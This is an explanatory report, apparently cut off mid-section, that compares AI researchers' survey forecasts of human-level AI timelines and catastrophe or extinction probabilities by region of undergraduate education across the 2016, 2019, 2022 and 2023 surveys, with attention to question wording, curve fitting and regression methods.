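# How AI researchers' estimates of AI catastrophe differ by region and country

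## What the surveys ask and how they assign researchers to regions

Since 2016, a handful of large surveys have asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do everything people can do, and how likely the result is to be a disaster. Some also report the answers by region. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia have repeatedly expected advanced AI sooner than those who took theirs in North America. In 2023, the Asian-educated group gave a higher median probability of human extinction from AI, but also put more probability on an extremely good outcome.

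Most of the evidence comes from four surveys of researchers who publish at leading machine learning venues. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys with academic co-authors. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported the 2019 survey.

### When AI arrives and how it turns out

A timeline estimate is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A catastrophe estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or something about as bad and permanent. The two are easy to confuse because someone who expects powerful AI soon sounds worried about it.

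A researcher who expects machines to match humans sooner can still give a lower estimate of catastrophe. In an invented example, Ana is certain that machines will match humans at everything within 20 years, and she puts the chance of catastrophe once they do at 2%. Ben gives only an 80% chance that this happens within 100 years and expects a much longer wait than Ana, but he puts the chance of catastrophe once it does happen at 25%. If only such machines could cause the catastrophe, Ana's estimate for the next 100 years is 100% × 2% = 2%, and Ben's is 80% × 25% = 20%.

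Timing affects the second number slightly. If Ben became certain that the machines would arrive within the century, his answer would rise from 20% to 25%, but timing alone could not raise it further. He might also believe that a fast arrival is more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare, but that would be a separate opinion about risk.

### The timing questions

Most timeline results concern high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017), which reports the 2016 survey, defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. They are also asked to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so HLMI could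 exist by this definition while nearly everyone still has a job.

Zhang and colleagues asked most of their 2019 respondents to forecast a less demanding milestone, "human-level" machine intelligence, defined as machines that collectively beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Other things being equal, respondents should forecast earlier dates for a less demanding milestone.

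A smaller, randomly chosen group of respondents in the AI Impacts surveys is asked instead about full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that the 2023 group forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 but even odds of full automation only by 2116. They do not know why the dates are so far apart, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two questions ought to have nearly the same answer. The automation question comes after a run of questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), and only the HLMI question includes the assumption about undisrupted science. Because the answers differ so much, a regional gap in HLMI dates is no guide to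 the size of the regional gap on full automation.

Both questions also come in two framings, and each respondent gets the same one throughout. Half get the fixed-probabilities framing, which asks how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years framing, which asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. The full-automation question uses 50 years instead of 40, a mismatch that began as a mistake and that later surveys kept for consistency.

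The framing changes respondents' answers, although it would make no difference to someone with consistent beliefs, because both versions ask for points on the same rising probability curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw HLMI answers from 2023. The median respondent said 20 years when asked when the chance would reach 50%, but the median answer for the chance within 20 years was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. Nobody has established which framing produces better forecasts, so the survey teams combine them. Because framings are assigned at random, they should not by themselves create a gap between regions, unless a regional group is small enough for the split to be uneven or one region is more sensitive to framing than another.

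### From three answers to a group forecast

Each respondent supplies three points, each one a date paired with a probability. To turn these into a full curve, the analysts fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times, in which the probability starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve, a shape and a scale. If the respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for t₁, t₂ and t₃ years from now, and F(t) is the probability on the curve at t years, a computer looks for the shape and scale that make this sum as small as possible:

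(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

A respondent might say 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50, the median raw answers in the 2023 fixed-probabilities framing. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fits these answers closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates. The fit is not always this close, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave 90% at 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he refitted everyone's answers with more flexible curves that hit all three points, the group forecast hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues point out that a gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come.

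To get a group forecast, Grace and colleagues average the probabilities from the individual curves for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average crosses 50%. Averaging people's dates instead would not work well because a few respondents give enormous numbers. In 2023, the mean raw answer to the 50% question was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. For their main results, Zhang and colleagues drew a single curve using the median shape and median scale across respondents. For the 2019 data, the choice of method made little difference to the 50% date.

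When researchers' probabilities are averaged, a minority of sceptics can delay the group's date by years. Suppose three researchers share the curve just described, with even odds at 20 years, and a fourth thinks HLMI is centuries away. For decades the fourth adds almost nothing to the average, so the average reaches 50% only when the other three reach 67%. That takes 29 years, nine years longer than without the sceptic. When two regions' dates differ, as Asia's and North America's did by 44 years in 2016, the headline dates alone are not enough to tell whether opinion differs generally or one region just has a bigger minority of sceptics.

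### The catastrophe questions

Every respondent in 2023 received the question about extremely bad outcomes. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and split 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity: "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", good, neutral, bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The extinction question asks for a single probability and has three wordings. The general one asks how likely it is that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second asks about the same outcome when it comes from human inability to control future advanced AI. The third repeats the general wording and adds a limit of 100 years. Each respondent sees one of the three, at random. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group's page of results, gives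 these figures for all regions together:

| Question | Assumes HLMI exists? | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome | Yes | None | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction, general wording | No | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction through loss of control | No | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction within 100 years | No | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The third row has a higher median than the question about extinction from AI in general, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two medians are inconsistent with each other. The wording moved the median by five percentage points, as much as the difference between the Asian and North American medians that year.

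The mean in the first row is also odd. It is the lowest of the four, even though the question tells respondents to assume that HLMI exists, which should raise the estimate of anyone who thinks only HLMI could do this much damage. The format may be part of the reason, since respondents had to divide 100 points among this outcome and four others. Some respondents may also have had weaker AI in mind when they answered the extinction question.

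Two researchers who both answer 10% may also be thinking of quite different events. AI Impacts acknowledges in its methods *FAQ* that the answers do not separate literal extinction from permanent disempowerment, and that respondents' written comments sometimes mention outcomes other than extinction.

The means are well above the medians because many people answer zero or a few percent, while a minority give very high numbers. For example, ten imaginary respondents who answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the same as the real figures for the general wording. If the two in the middle answered 10 instead of 5, the median would double to 10%, but the mean would rise only to 17.2%. A region with twice the median of another may therefore differ from it a lot or very little, and readers need the mean or the full spread of answers to tell which.

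The medians for the five outcomes also need not sum to 100%, even though each respondent's probabilities do. In 2023, the medians summed to 75%. A region's list of medians therefore doesn't represent the opinion of a typical person there.

### Four ways to assign a region

All four surveys group respondents by the region where they took their undergraduate degree. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes this as a proxy for country of origin, and warns that many of its Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia when surveyed. A survey could instead group people by the country where they work, their nationality, or the language of their questionnaire.

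A hypothetical researcher, Lin, took a bachelor's degree in Beijing, moved to the United States for a doctorate and now works at a company in California. A survey that groups researchers by undergraduate region will always count Lin as Asian, while one that groups them by country of work will count Lin as American. A survey that uses nationality will count Lin as Chinese before naturalisation and American afterwards, even if Lin's opinions stay the same. If surveys are grouped by language, Lin's answers to an English questionnaire will be combined with those of colleagues in California and of former classmates in Beijing who completed the same form. A Chinese-language survey distributed at Chinese universities would probably never reach Lin.

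The best measure depends on the explanation being considered. Undergraduate region is a fair choice if upbringing or early education shapes views of AI, though it misclassifies someone who grew up in Beijing and went to college in Toronto. Country of work fits better if the cause is the local press, the employer or what people can safely say in public, and under that measure Lin is grouped with the Americans.

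The regions are broad. "Asia" includes China, India, Japan and South Korea. The 2016 analysis had a separate category for the Middle East, while the 2023 timeline chart has only Asia, Europe, North America and everywhere else. The labels are also used inconsistently. Grace and colleagues write that "people in Asia" were less likely than average to respond to the 2023 survey, but AI Impacts describes what appears to be the same figure as covering people who were undergraduates in Asia. A researcher who studied in Asia and now lives elsewhere would fit only the second description.

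## The 2016 survey: a 44-year gap between Asia and North America

The best-known regional difference comes from the first of the four surveys. In May and June 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The invitation email left out the survey's subject so that people with strong opinions about it would not be more likely to reply. Each person received a random selection of the questions, which took about 12 minutes to answer. The 352 people who responded (21%) came from 43 countries, and 82% of them worked in academia.

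As a group, the respondents gave even odds of HLMI within 45 years. The 68 who took their first degree in Asia gave even odds by 2046, 30 years away, while the 64 who took theirs in North America gave even odds by 2090, 74 years away. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years, 36 respondents) and the United States (76 years, 53 respondents).

China and India account for 56 of the 68 people in the Asia group, leaving 12 for Japan, South Korea and the rest of the continent. The North America group is mostly the United States.

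The Chinese and American figures, which the team calls medians, come from averaged curves, like the other headline dates, and not from the answer of the middle person in each group. In the blog post *Some survey results!*, the survey's lead author describes the figures of 30 and 74 years as "basically a mean" (Grace, 2017). A minority of sceptics may therefore have made North America's date later.

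Respondents seem to have had little idea how far apart they were. More than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

### The regression

The team also ran a regression, which estimates how much each of several characteristics matters while holding the others fixed. The regression is a better guide than the headline dates to whether opinion differed generally, because it uses each person's own 50% date rather than a group average.

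The regression predicts the natural logarithm of the number of years until HLMI. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps are equal ratios, so the difference between 10 and 20 years counts for as much as the difference between 100 and 200. This suits forecasts that run from a few years to several centuries. Asia is the reference group, which means that the coefficient for every other region is a comparison with people who studied in Asia. North America's coefficient is 1.05, and turning it into a ratio takes two steps:

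log(North American years) − log(Asian years) = 1.05

North American years ÷ Asian years = e^1.05 ≈ 2.9

So a researcher who studied in North America expected to wait about 2.9 times as long as a similar researcher who studied in Asia. If the researcher who studied in Asia said 20 years, the regression would predict about 57 years for the one who studied in North America. Europe's coefficient is 0.52, and e^0.52 is about 1.7, so the prediction for a similar researcher who studied in Europe would be 34 years. Researchers who studied in North America also expected to wait about 1.7 times as long as those who studied in Europe, which puts Europe almost exactly halfway between the other two regions on a logarithmic scale.

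These ratios are rough. The published standard errors imply a 95% range of about 1.9 to 4.3 for North America and 1.1 to 2.6 for Europe. The low end is nearly a doubling for North America but almost no difference for Europe. The estimates for the Middle East and the remaining regions are slightly below Asia's, but with so few respondents, the true values could easily be above it.

The headline dates give a ratio of 74 to 30, or about 2.5, so the two methods roughly agree. This agreement makes it unlikely that a few extreme sceptics created the gap, because logarithms shrink their very large estimates and the team used a robust regression, which gives less weight to answers far from the general pattern. A large minority of sceptics could still explain much of the gap.

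The regression controls for gender, number of citations, years since starting a doctorate, and the question framing each person received. Of these, only the framing had a clear effect, and it was much smaller than the difference between Asia and North America. Regional differences in researchers' seniority or citation counts therefore do not explain the gap.

But the regression leaves out several things that could matter more. It has no term for country of residence, so it cannot separate the effect of studying in China from that of working there, and many of the Asian respondents had moved abroad. It also has no term for employer or research area. The team had asked people which area they had worked in longest and how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive. Either answer might differ by region and be related to timelines. For instance, a person who has hardly considered the question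 may just pick a round number.

### Forecasts for particular jobs

The table shows estimates from respondents who were asked about occupations instead of HLMI. It gives the number of years from 2016 until automation would have a 50% chance of being feasible. The figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, except for the last column, which was added for this report.

| Job | Asia | Europe | North America | North America ÷ Asia |
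|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 1.1 |
| All jobs (full automation) | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 1.6 |

People who studied in Asia gave earlier dates than people who studied in North America in every row, but the gap varies widely. For truck drivers it is only 0.4 years, while for retail salespeople the North American date is twice as far away as the Asian one.

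The last column varies more than it should if Asian-educated researchers simply expected everything in AI to happen sooner. The regions' disagreement also doesn't consistently grow for more distant events. The retail forecasts are near-term but far apart, while the AI researcher forecasts run to a century or more and differ by only 13% between Asia and North America. Europe's position relative to the other regions also changes by occupation. Its respondents gave the latest dates for truck drivers and surgeons, but the earliest, by 29 years, for AI researchers.

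Some of this unevenness is probably noise. The team published neither the number of people behind each figure nor a margin of error, and each regional group probably had a few dozen people at most. The Asian column also puts the automation of AI researchers at 109 years and the automation of every job, including theirs, at 104, which is impossible. Either some respondents contradicted themselves or the curve fitting distorted their long-range answers. Five years is a small error in a forecast of a century, but it is a reason not to read much into the 15-year gap between Asia and North America on the automation of AI researchers.

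Estimates varied more by question than by region. Respondents educated in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and full automation 104 years away. That 74-year difference is larger than the 44-year gap between Asia and North America.

### No regional catastrophe estimates

Besides timelines, the 2016 survey asked about the probability of an extremely bad outcome. The median answer was 5%, against 20% for an extremely good outcome. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives only whole-sample figures for these answers and for those on safety research, which 48% of respondents thought society should prioritise more than it did.

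AI Impacts' results page doesn't break down answers to the extremely-bad-outcome question by region either. It also doesn't include the dataset, though Grace wrote in 2017 that the team hoped to share it "sometime soon". The published results therefore don't show how worried researchers educated in Asia were about catastrophe in 2016 compared with those educated in North America.

The timeline gap cannot replace the missing figures, because respondents must answer the question assuming HLMI will exist, regardless of when they expect it.

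At least 20 outlets discussed the survey, according to AI Impacts' list of press coverage, *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*. They commonly emphasised both the difference between Asian and North American estimates and the 5% chance of a catastrophically bad outcome. A reader who saw both in one article could reasonably have assumed that the regions differed on catastrophe too.

### The forecasts ten years later

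Every regional group put the automation of AI researchers at least 80 years away. Counted from 2016, the estimates are 2096 for respondents who studied in Europe, 2125 for Asia and about 2140 for North America.

AI systems already do much of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was above 90% by November.

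AI has taken on more of a researcher's job than writing code. In early 2026 it led about 1% of Anthropic's research and development work, with people supervising only at a high level. By August it led 26%. Pistillo and colleagues note that in November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour.

This has made research faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's work between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

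The 2016 respondents were forecasting machines that could do the whole job better and more cheaply than a person, and these developments fall short of that. People at these companies still choose the broad direction of research and make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company does not yet have a system that can design and develop its own successor without help.

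*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a test of what AI agents could do in mid-2026. The experimenters gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the two conferences from which the 2016 survey drew its sample. They then asked the human researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. For example, they misjudged what counts as publishable and were bad at abandoning dead ends.

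The 2016 forecasts have not strictly failed yet. AI Impacts' results page reports that respondents given the fixed-years framing gave a median 0% chance of automating AI researchers within 10 years, 1% within 20 and 10% within 50. The 10-year forecast has held, since the job still exists in 2026. The 20-year forecast, a 1% chance by 2036, now looks far too low. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading AI companies expect to hand over all of their research and development to AI between 2027 and 2028. The companies may be too optimistic, and they have commercial reasons to be, but even if they are wrong by several years, 1% would still look like a serious underestimate. Chan and colleagues, many of whom work outside those companies, also take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

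The regional estimates of 80 years or more exaggerate how late the typical answer was. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI researchers would be automated within 50 years, by 2066. The table's dates are later because they combine both framings and average respondents' curves. But even 2066 looks very late in 2026.

The same researchers did much better on narrower and nearer tasks, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that they had expected nine of these milestones to be reached by early 2023, and that ten had been. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the milestone was reached, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always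 answers 50% scores 0.25. He also found that the score would have been worse if all their predicted times had been longer or shorter by a factor of 1.5. So the 2016 respondents were not too cautious about AI in general, at least over the first seven years. Their forecasts look bad only for the automation of an entire profession, AI research.

It is too early to score the HLMI forecasts, though opinion has since moved towards the Asian one. The 2023 survey's date for all regions together was 2047, only a year later than the date Asian-educated respondents gave in 2016. For the automation of AI researchers' jobs, the Europeans gave the earliest date, 2096. That was 44 years before the North Americans' date, coincidentally the same as the HLMI gap between Asia and North America, but it is still too far off to be good evidence that the Europeans had better foresight.

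## The 2019 survey: a repeat with a changed definition

Three years later, Zhang and colleagues, a team that partly overlapped with the first, repeated the survey with new respondents. They found a regional gap in the same direction, though probably smaller. They wrote to all 2,652 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in 2018 and collected answers in September and October 2019. They reopened the survey for a few days in March 2020 because a technical error had removed questions from some people's forms.

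The survey received 524 responses, a 20% response rate, but only 296 were usable for forecasts. Of the rest, 214 people skipped the forecasting questions, 12 gave answers in which an event became less likely to have happened as time passed, and two typed text instead of a number. The HLMI results come from 289 people.

### An easier milestone, but almost the same date

The 2019 definition is less demanding. It takes its list of tasks from O*NET, a database of what existing occupations involve. It does not require machines to be cheaper than people, and it can be met even if machines are still unable to do nearly a tenth of the tasks.

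Respondents gave even odds of reaching this milestone by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also reanalysed the 2016 answers with the same statistical method and got 2058 for the harder definition, two years earlier, even though a harder milestone would be expected to come later.

Many respondents seem to have answered with a general idea of human-level AI in mind and paid little attention to the exact wording. This seems more likely than researchers becoming more pessimistic about progress between the surveys, because the 2019 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 narrower milestones. For example, the date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034.

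Everyone in the 2019 sample saw the same wording, so the new definition cannot have created a regional gap within that sample. It does make the size of the gap harder to compare with that in 2016.

### The regional gap in timelines

Of the 289 people, 94 took their first degree in Asia, 73 in Europe and 67 in North America. The Asian group was more varied than in 2016, with 28 of the 94 from countries other than China and India. Zhang and colleagues plot a forecast curve for each region but do not print the dates, so the numerical evidence comes from their regressions.

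Zhang and colleagues write that Asian-educated respondents gave timelines 49% shorter than North American-educated ones, in a model with only demographic predictors (gender, years since first degree and undergraduate region). The Asia coefficient in their supplement, −0.472, implies a smaller difference. Converted to a ratio as in 2016, it gives e^−0.472 ≈ 0.62, or timelines 38% shorter. If a researcher who studied in North America said 60 years, the model would predict about 37 years for a similar researcher who studied in Asia, while a 49% reduction would give 31.

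The 49% figure probably comes from reading a coefficient as a percentage. This is accurate enough for small coefficients (−0.05 means 4.9% shorter) but not for large ones. The same passage gives the effect of question framing as 57%, but its coefficient of −0.570 means timelines are 43% shorter. The 49% also seems to come from a different model, the one with all the predictors, where the Asia coefficient is −0.495.

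The table compares the two models. The percentages and ranges were calculated for this report from the published coefficients and standard errors.

| Compared with North America | Demographic predictors only | All predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Asia: coefficient (standard error) | −0.472 (0.229) | −0.495 (0.230) |
| Asia: difference in waiting time | 38% shorter | 39% shorter |
| Asia: 95% range | 2% to 60% shorter | 4% to 61% shorter |
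| Europe: coefficient (standard error) | −0.207 (0.273) | −0.160 (0.264) |
| Europe: difference in waiting time | 19% shorter | 15% shorter |
| Europe: 95% range | 52% shorter to 39% longer | 49% shorter to 43% longer |

Zhang and colleagues also write that question framing was the only significant predictor in the full model. But in their table, the Asia coefficient has a star in both models, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if region made no difference. The coefficient is slightly larger in the full model.

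The full model adds variables that could have explained the gap: citations, working in academia, conference, familiarity with AI safety, question framing and how good or bad respondents expected HLMI to be. If the regions differed only because of these, adding them should have shrunk the Asia coefficient towards zero.

Country of work is still missing, although the team collected it. About 39% of respondents with a known first degree earned it in Asia, but only 12% of respondents worked there, so most of the Asian-educated group had moved away. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the country of a first degree can misidentify a person's origin up to 20% of the time. If those errors are random, they would make a real difference between people of different origins look smaller.

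### How strong is the evidence?

Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing these regressions to mention that none of the significant results would survive Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when a study runs many tests. The full model tests 16 coefficients. If none of them reflected a real effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. Holm's correction requires the smallest of the 16 p-values to be below about 0.003, and Asia's is about 0.03.

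The 2019 result is weak evidence on its own. But Holm's correction is most appropriate when researchers test many characteristics without knowing which will matter, and the 2016 survey had already found the same gap in the same direction. Finding it again in a new sample makes it less likely that chance explains both results.

The gap may have narrowed. The 2019 coefficients imply that North American-educated researchers expected to wait about 1.6 times as long as Asian-educated ones, down from 2.9 times in 2016. But the 2019 range (1.0 to 2.5) overlaps with the 2016 one (1.9 to 4.3), so the change could be noise. The new definition could also explain it, because the 2019 question no longer required machines to master the last few tasks, and North American sceptics may mainly have doubted that machines would master those.

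### The people who answered twice

Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had responded in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable forecasts from both years. This panel saw the original, harder definition both times. Its combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

People who took their first degree in Asia made up 14% of those who replied in 2019 and 29% of those who did not. Because Asian-educated respondents had given earlier dates in 2016, their lower response rate probably makes the panel's dates later. The effect may be small, because the panel's 2016 date is only four years later than the date for the whole 2016 sample.

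The shortage of Asian-educated people cannot by itself explain the move from 2062 to 2076. Both dates come from the same 49 people, so the proportion who studied in Asia did not change, and at least some of them must have changed their estimates.

The mix could still affect the size of the move if people from different regions changed their estimates by different amounts. Suppose the Asian-educated members kept their dates and everyone else moved theirs 20 years later. The simple average would move about 17 years later for a panel that was 14% Asian-educated, and about 14 years later for one that was 29%. Zhang and colleagues do not report the change by region. If Asian-educated people were also 14% of the final 49, there were only about seven of them, too few for a useful estimate.

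The panel may not have changed its mind. Anyone who gave the same number of years as in 2016 would have moved their date three years later. The rest of the move seems to come from the 22 people with the fixed-years framing, whose median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 with the fixed-probabilities framing, the median wait for even odds fell from 47 years to 40, which would move the date slightly earlier, from 2063 to 2059. In tests on the whole panel, a change as large as the one observed would arise by chance about one time in ten.

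### Catastrophe estimates without a regional breakdown

The 2019 survey repeated the question about an extremely bad outcome, and 373 people from the new sample and the panel answered it. The median estimate was 2%, down from 5% in 2016, and the mean was 7%. About 11% of respondents were certain that HLMI would be good or extremely good for humanity.

Zhang and colleagues' supplement compares answers to this question by survey year and by definition of HLMI, but not by region. Outsiders cannot make the regional comparison from the raw data, because the researchers promised respondents privacy and so cannot release all the individual answers (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a companion paper on the same survey).

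The timeline regression includes a score for how good or bad each respondent expected HLMI to be. The score averages the values of five outcomes, from +2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad), weighted by the probability the respondent gave each one. Its coefficient is close to zero (−0.028, with a standard error of 0.123), so people who expected HLMI sooner were not noticeably more optimistic or pessimistic about it.

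That is weak evidence about catastrophe estimates in particular, because very different opinions can produce the same score. Someone who splits their probability evenly between extremely good and extremely bad outcomes scores 0, as does someone who is certain of a neutral outcome.

### Safety research, alignment and trust by region

The companion paper breaks down support for safety research by region. Overall, 68% of respondents wanted society to prioritise this research more. Zhang and colleagues chart each region's average without printing the values, but report a regression that controls for gender, familiarity with AI safety, type of employer and place of work. On a scale from −2 (much less priority) to 2 (much more), US-educated respondents scored 0.09 higher than Asian-educated ones, and European-educated respondents scored 0.13 higher. Neither difference is statistically significant.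 The 95% range for the US comparison is about −0.3 to 0.5, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible.

Support for safety research is also a poor substitute for a catastrophe estimate. The 2016 questionnaire listed research on long-term existential risks as an example of safety work. The 2019 questionnaire replaced the earlier examples with making algorithms interpretable, making systems robust to unusual inputs, and making their behaviour match the operator's intentions. A researcher could want more of all three simply because current systems are unreliable.

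The table gives average answers to some of the companion paper's other questions, with between 25 and 101 people behind each figure.

| Question | Scale | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of making AI safe and aligned with human values | 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.23 | 2.18 |
| Importance of preventing abusive AI surveillance | 0 to 3 | 2.39 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Familiarity with AI safety | 0 to 4 | 2.16 | 2.12 | 2.45 |
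| Trust in OpenAI | 0 to 3 | 1.76 | 1.36 | 1.44 |
| Trust in Google | 0 to 3 | 1.61 | 1.12 | 1.43 |
| Support for research on lethal autonomous weapons | −2 to 2 | −1.13 | −1.46 | −1.30 |

The first row is the most relevant to catastrophe. Asian-educated respondents rated alignment higher than the other two groups did, and the difference from the North American group is larger than chance would usually produce. But the survey covered 13 issues, so at least one such difference could easily appear by chance. Asian-educated respondents also gave surveillance the lowest rating of the three groups, so they did not rate every issue higher.

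The trust questions could instead suggest lower catastrophe estimates, since people who trust AI developers may expect them to avoid a disaster. Asian-educated respondents trusted OpenAI and Google more than the other groups did. The differences were larger between countries. On the same scale of 0 to 3, people who studied in China rated their trust in Western technology companies at 1.56 on average and in Chinese ones at 1.29, while people who studied in the United States gave ratings of 1.16 and 0.46. A researcher who considers alignment very important and also trusts the companies working on it could reasonably give either a high or a low catastrophe estimate.

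## The 2022 and 2023 surveys: catastrophe estimates by region

Of the four surveys, only the 2023 one has published catastrophe estimates by region. On the extinction question, the median answer was 10% among researchers who earned their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who earned it in North America or Europe. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, the median was 5% for every group.

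### The two samples

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) went to about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. They came from a random half of that year's authors, because another survey team was contacting the other half. Between June and August, 738 people (17%) replied.

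The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents. Grace and colleagues wrote to every researcher they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in one journal (JMLR). They offered $50 for taking part, and 15% of the 18,459 people with working email addresses responded. The survey ran in October 2023, after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety. The results came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

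Adding four venues seems to have made little difference to the timelines. The dates for HLMI given by people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed by about three months from those given by people who had published only at the new venues.

### An 11-year gap in timelines

The 2023 respondents who forecast HLMI and whose undergraduate region is known include 624 who studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. Those who studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. Grace and colleagues plot a forecast curve for each region but don't state the regional dates. They call the difference between Asia and North America significant in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but don't give its size for the two later surveys.

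The drop from 44 years in 2016 to these 11 years doesn't necessarily mean that the regions have moved much closer together, because the two figures use different comparison groups. The 2016 figure is the gap between Asia and North America, where the dates were especially late. The comparison group for the 2023 figure contains more Europeans than North Americans, and in 2016 Europe was about halfway between Asia and North America.

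All the forecast dates have also moved closer. In 2016, the whole sample gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. By 2023, that had fallen to 24 years. If everyone halves their forecast, the gap between two groups in years also halves, even though the ratio between their forecasts stays the same.

A rough calculation can make the two surveys comparable by treating the date for a whole sample as the average of its groups' dates, weighted by group size. Asian-educated people made up about 26% of those who forecast HLMI in 2016 and 39% in 2023.

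| Years until even odds of HLMI | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30 | about 17 |
| Everyone else | about 50 | about 28 |
| Gap | about 20 | 11 |
| Everyone else ÷ Asia | about 1.7 | about 1.6 |

On this comparison the gap fell from about 20 years to 11, almost entirely because forecasts became shorter overall. The ratio of the expected wait outside Asia to the expected wait in Asia was about the same in 2023 as in 2016. These figures are approximate, since averaged curves do not combine exactly this way and the 2016 groups were small, but they give no reason to think that the regional disagreement has mostly gone away.

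### The catastrophe estimates

The table combines the published medians, in percent, for the two catastrophe questions. The first five columns of figures are from the question about five long-run outcomes, and the last is from the extinction question.

| Group | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
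| North America | 10 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Other location | 10 | 25 | 20 | 17.5 | 5 | 5 (Europe) |
| Industry | 12.75 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Academia | 10 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Had thought more about it | 15 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| Had thought less about it | 10 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 5 |

Europe has no row of its own for the five outcomes, so "other location" presumably consists mostly of Europeans.

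Asian-educated researchers appear the most optimistic of the three regional groups on the five-outcome question, with the highest medians for both good outcomes and the lowest for the outcome that is bad but not extremely bad. However, they appear the most worried on the extinction question. Largely the same people answered both questions, since AI Impacts reports that 97% of respondents answered the first and 95% answered some version of the second.

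### How two people can double a median

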